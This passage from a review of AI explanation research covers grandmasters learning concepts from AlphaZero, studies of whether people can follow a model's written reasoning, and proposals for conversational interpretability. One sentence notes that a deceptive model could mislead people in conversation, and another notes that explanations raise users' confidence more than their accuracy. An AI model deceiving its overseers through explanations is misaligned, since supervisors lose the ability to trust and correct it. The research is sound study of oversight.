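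Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. For each concept, they solved four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved four new puzzles. In one example position, AlphaZero moves its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead continue attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook.

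| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The paper prints the last grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, but the percentage beside it and the number of concepts both imply a total of 16.

All four improved, by an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because these results imply at least 0.32. The average gain would still be significant at the usual threshold (p of about 0.02) if the 13 concepts were independent, but they came from only four people.

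The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, although they think players this strong do that anyway. They could have tested this by showing some players solutions from unrelated positions, as they did with the student network. Without a control group, the study can't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

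The grandmasters' lessons also consisted only of positions and moves, with no rule, label or description, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. The researchers tried to describe one concept in words and admitted that their description might not fully capture it. If the improvement is real, it shows that experts can learn from a network without a verbal explanation. But the grandmasters could draw on the many chess concepts they already knew, and a beginner would have to search for the pattern without them.

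### Can people follow a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may seem to explain the answer. Levy and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as depending on the removed sentence.

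Eighty university graduates each answered 50 questions with four options. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Neither taking longer nor having experience with AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints. The model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the reader has to find the sentence it depends on. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model starts to plan its approach instead. Another earlier sentence contains the 60-metre figure, but removing it makes no difference, presumably because the figure is also in the problem.

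Most readers would look for the sentence that justifies the claim, but to pass the test they must find the one that led the model to make it. The low scores are therefore good evidence that people can't tell from a model's text what caused it to write something, but they don't show that people misunderstand the argument. Someone could follow every step of the arithmetic and still fail. The change may not affect the final answer either, since a model that starts by planning could reach the same total. People scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is below chance and suggests that Qwen-3's text misled them.

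Predicting what a model will do next is closer to the forward simulation tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy changed little, from a two-point drop to a six-point gain in percentage terms, depending on the type of question. The sample is small, but such a large rise in confidence with so little improvement in accuracy is a problem for anyone supervising a model.

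Explanations like these do contain some usable information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models predicted another model's behaviour better when given that model's explanations, which helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answers. People may fail to extract this information, or may need it in another form. The study of Reddit posts showed that explanations that work for a machine reader do not necessarily work for a human one.

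The reasoning text that works best for training a model may also be hard for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text as training material for smaller models. DeepSeek R1's original text produced the best results, but 100 participants rated it the least interpretable. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations were easier to follow, though a summary adds another step at which the account can depart from what the model did.

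### Explaining through conversation

Unlike a fixed text, which has to suit every reader, a tutor can find out what a particular reader knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models could be such tutors. In their proposal, a model would work out over several exchanges what the user understands and where they are confused, and would offer help without waiting for the right question. The user would in turn come to understand the model better.

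They imagine a chess tutor with AlphaZero's knowledge. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it introduces a new concept through puzzles suited to the player's level and lets the player ask questions. The tutor could also name the concept so that they can both refer to it in later lessons.

This would address both of the reader's limits. The tutor could keep the rule short by skipping definitions the reader already knows, and present it one part at a time. It could check that the reader understands each part before moving on, and go back if they had missed the first step, as many did in the Edinburgh experiments. This depends on the model judging the reader's knowledge correctly, which is difficult even for human teachers.

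Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account, because it covers only what comes up. A deceptive model could also mislead people in conversation, so they recommend methods that inspect the network directly when the stakes are high. Even a cooperative model often can't accurately explain its own behavior. Conversations also leave no single explanation for other people to check, although the model could write a summary at the end.

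Testing is also difficult because each person's questions change the explanation, so no two participants receive the same one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiment, suggest asking people to predict how the model would classify new examples, or measuring whether they get better at the task, for instance whether a chess player's rating goes up.

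Early trials of conversational help have had mixed results. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared two kinds of help with charts of a prediction model, a language model that answered questions and a fixed list of questions and answers. People scored 50 percent on understanding with the language model and 47 percent with the list (p = 0.63), where guessing would give 20 percent. With 42 participants, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

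*Explanation Navigator* (2026) had more success with a narrower aim. Its conversational guide is meant to stop people from drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. For example, a score for how much income mattered in one loan decision doesn't show what would happen if the income doubled. On some test questions, people were right 40 percent of the time with the ordinary explanation, 49 percent when they were also told what it did and didn't cover, and 72 percent with the guide. The guide's advantage differed between questions the explanation could answer and questions it couldn't. The guide may have worked better than the general-purpose assistant because it targeted a known mistake. But the two trials also used different comparison groups, and the assistant was compared with a fixed list of answers, which is a stronger baseline than an explanation alone.
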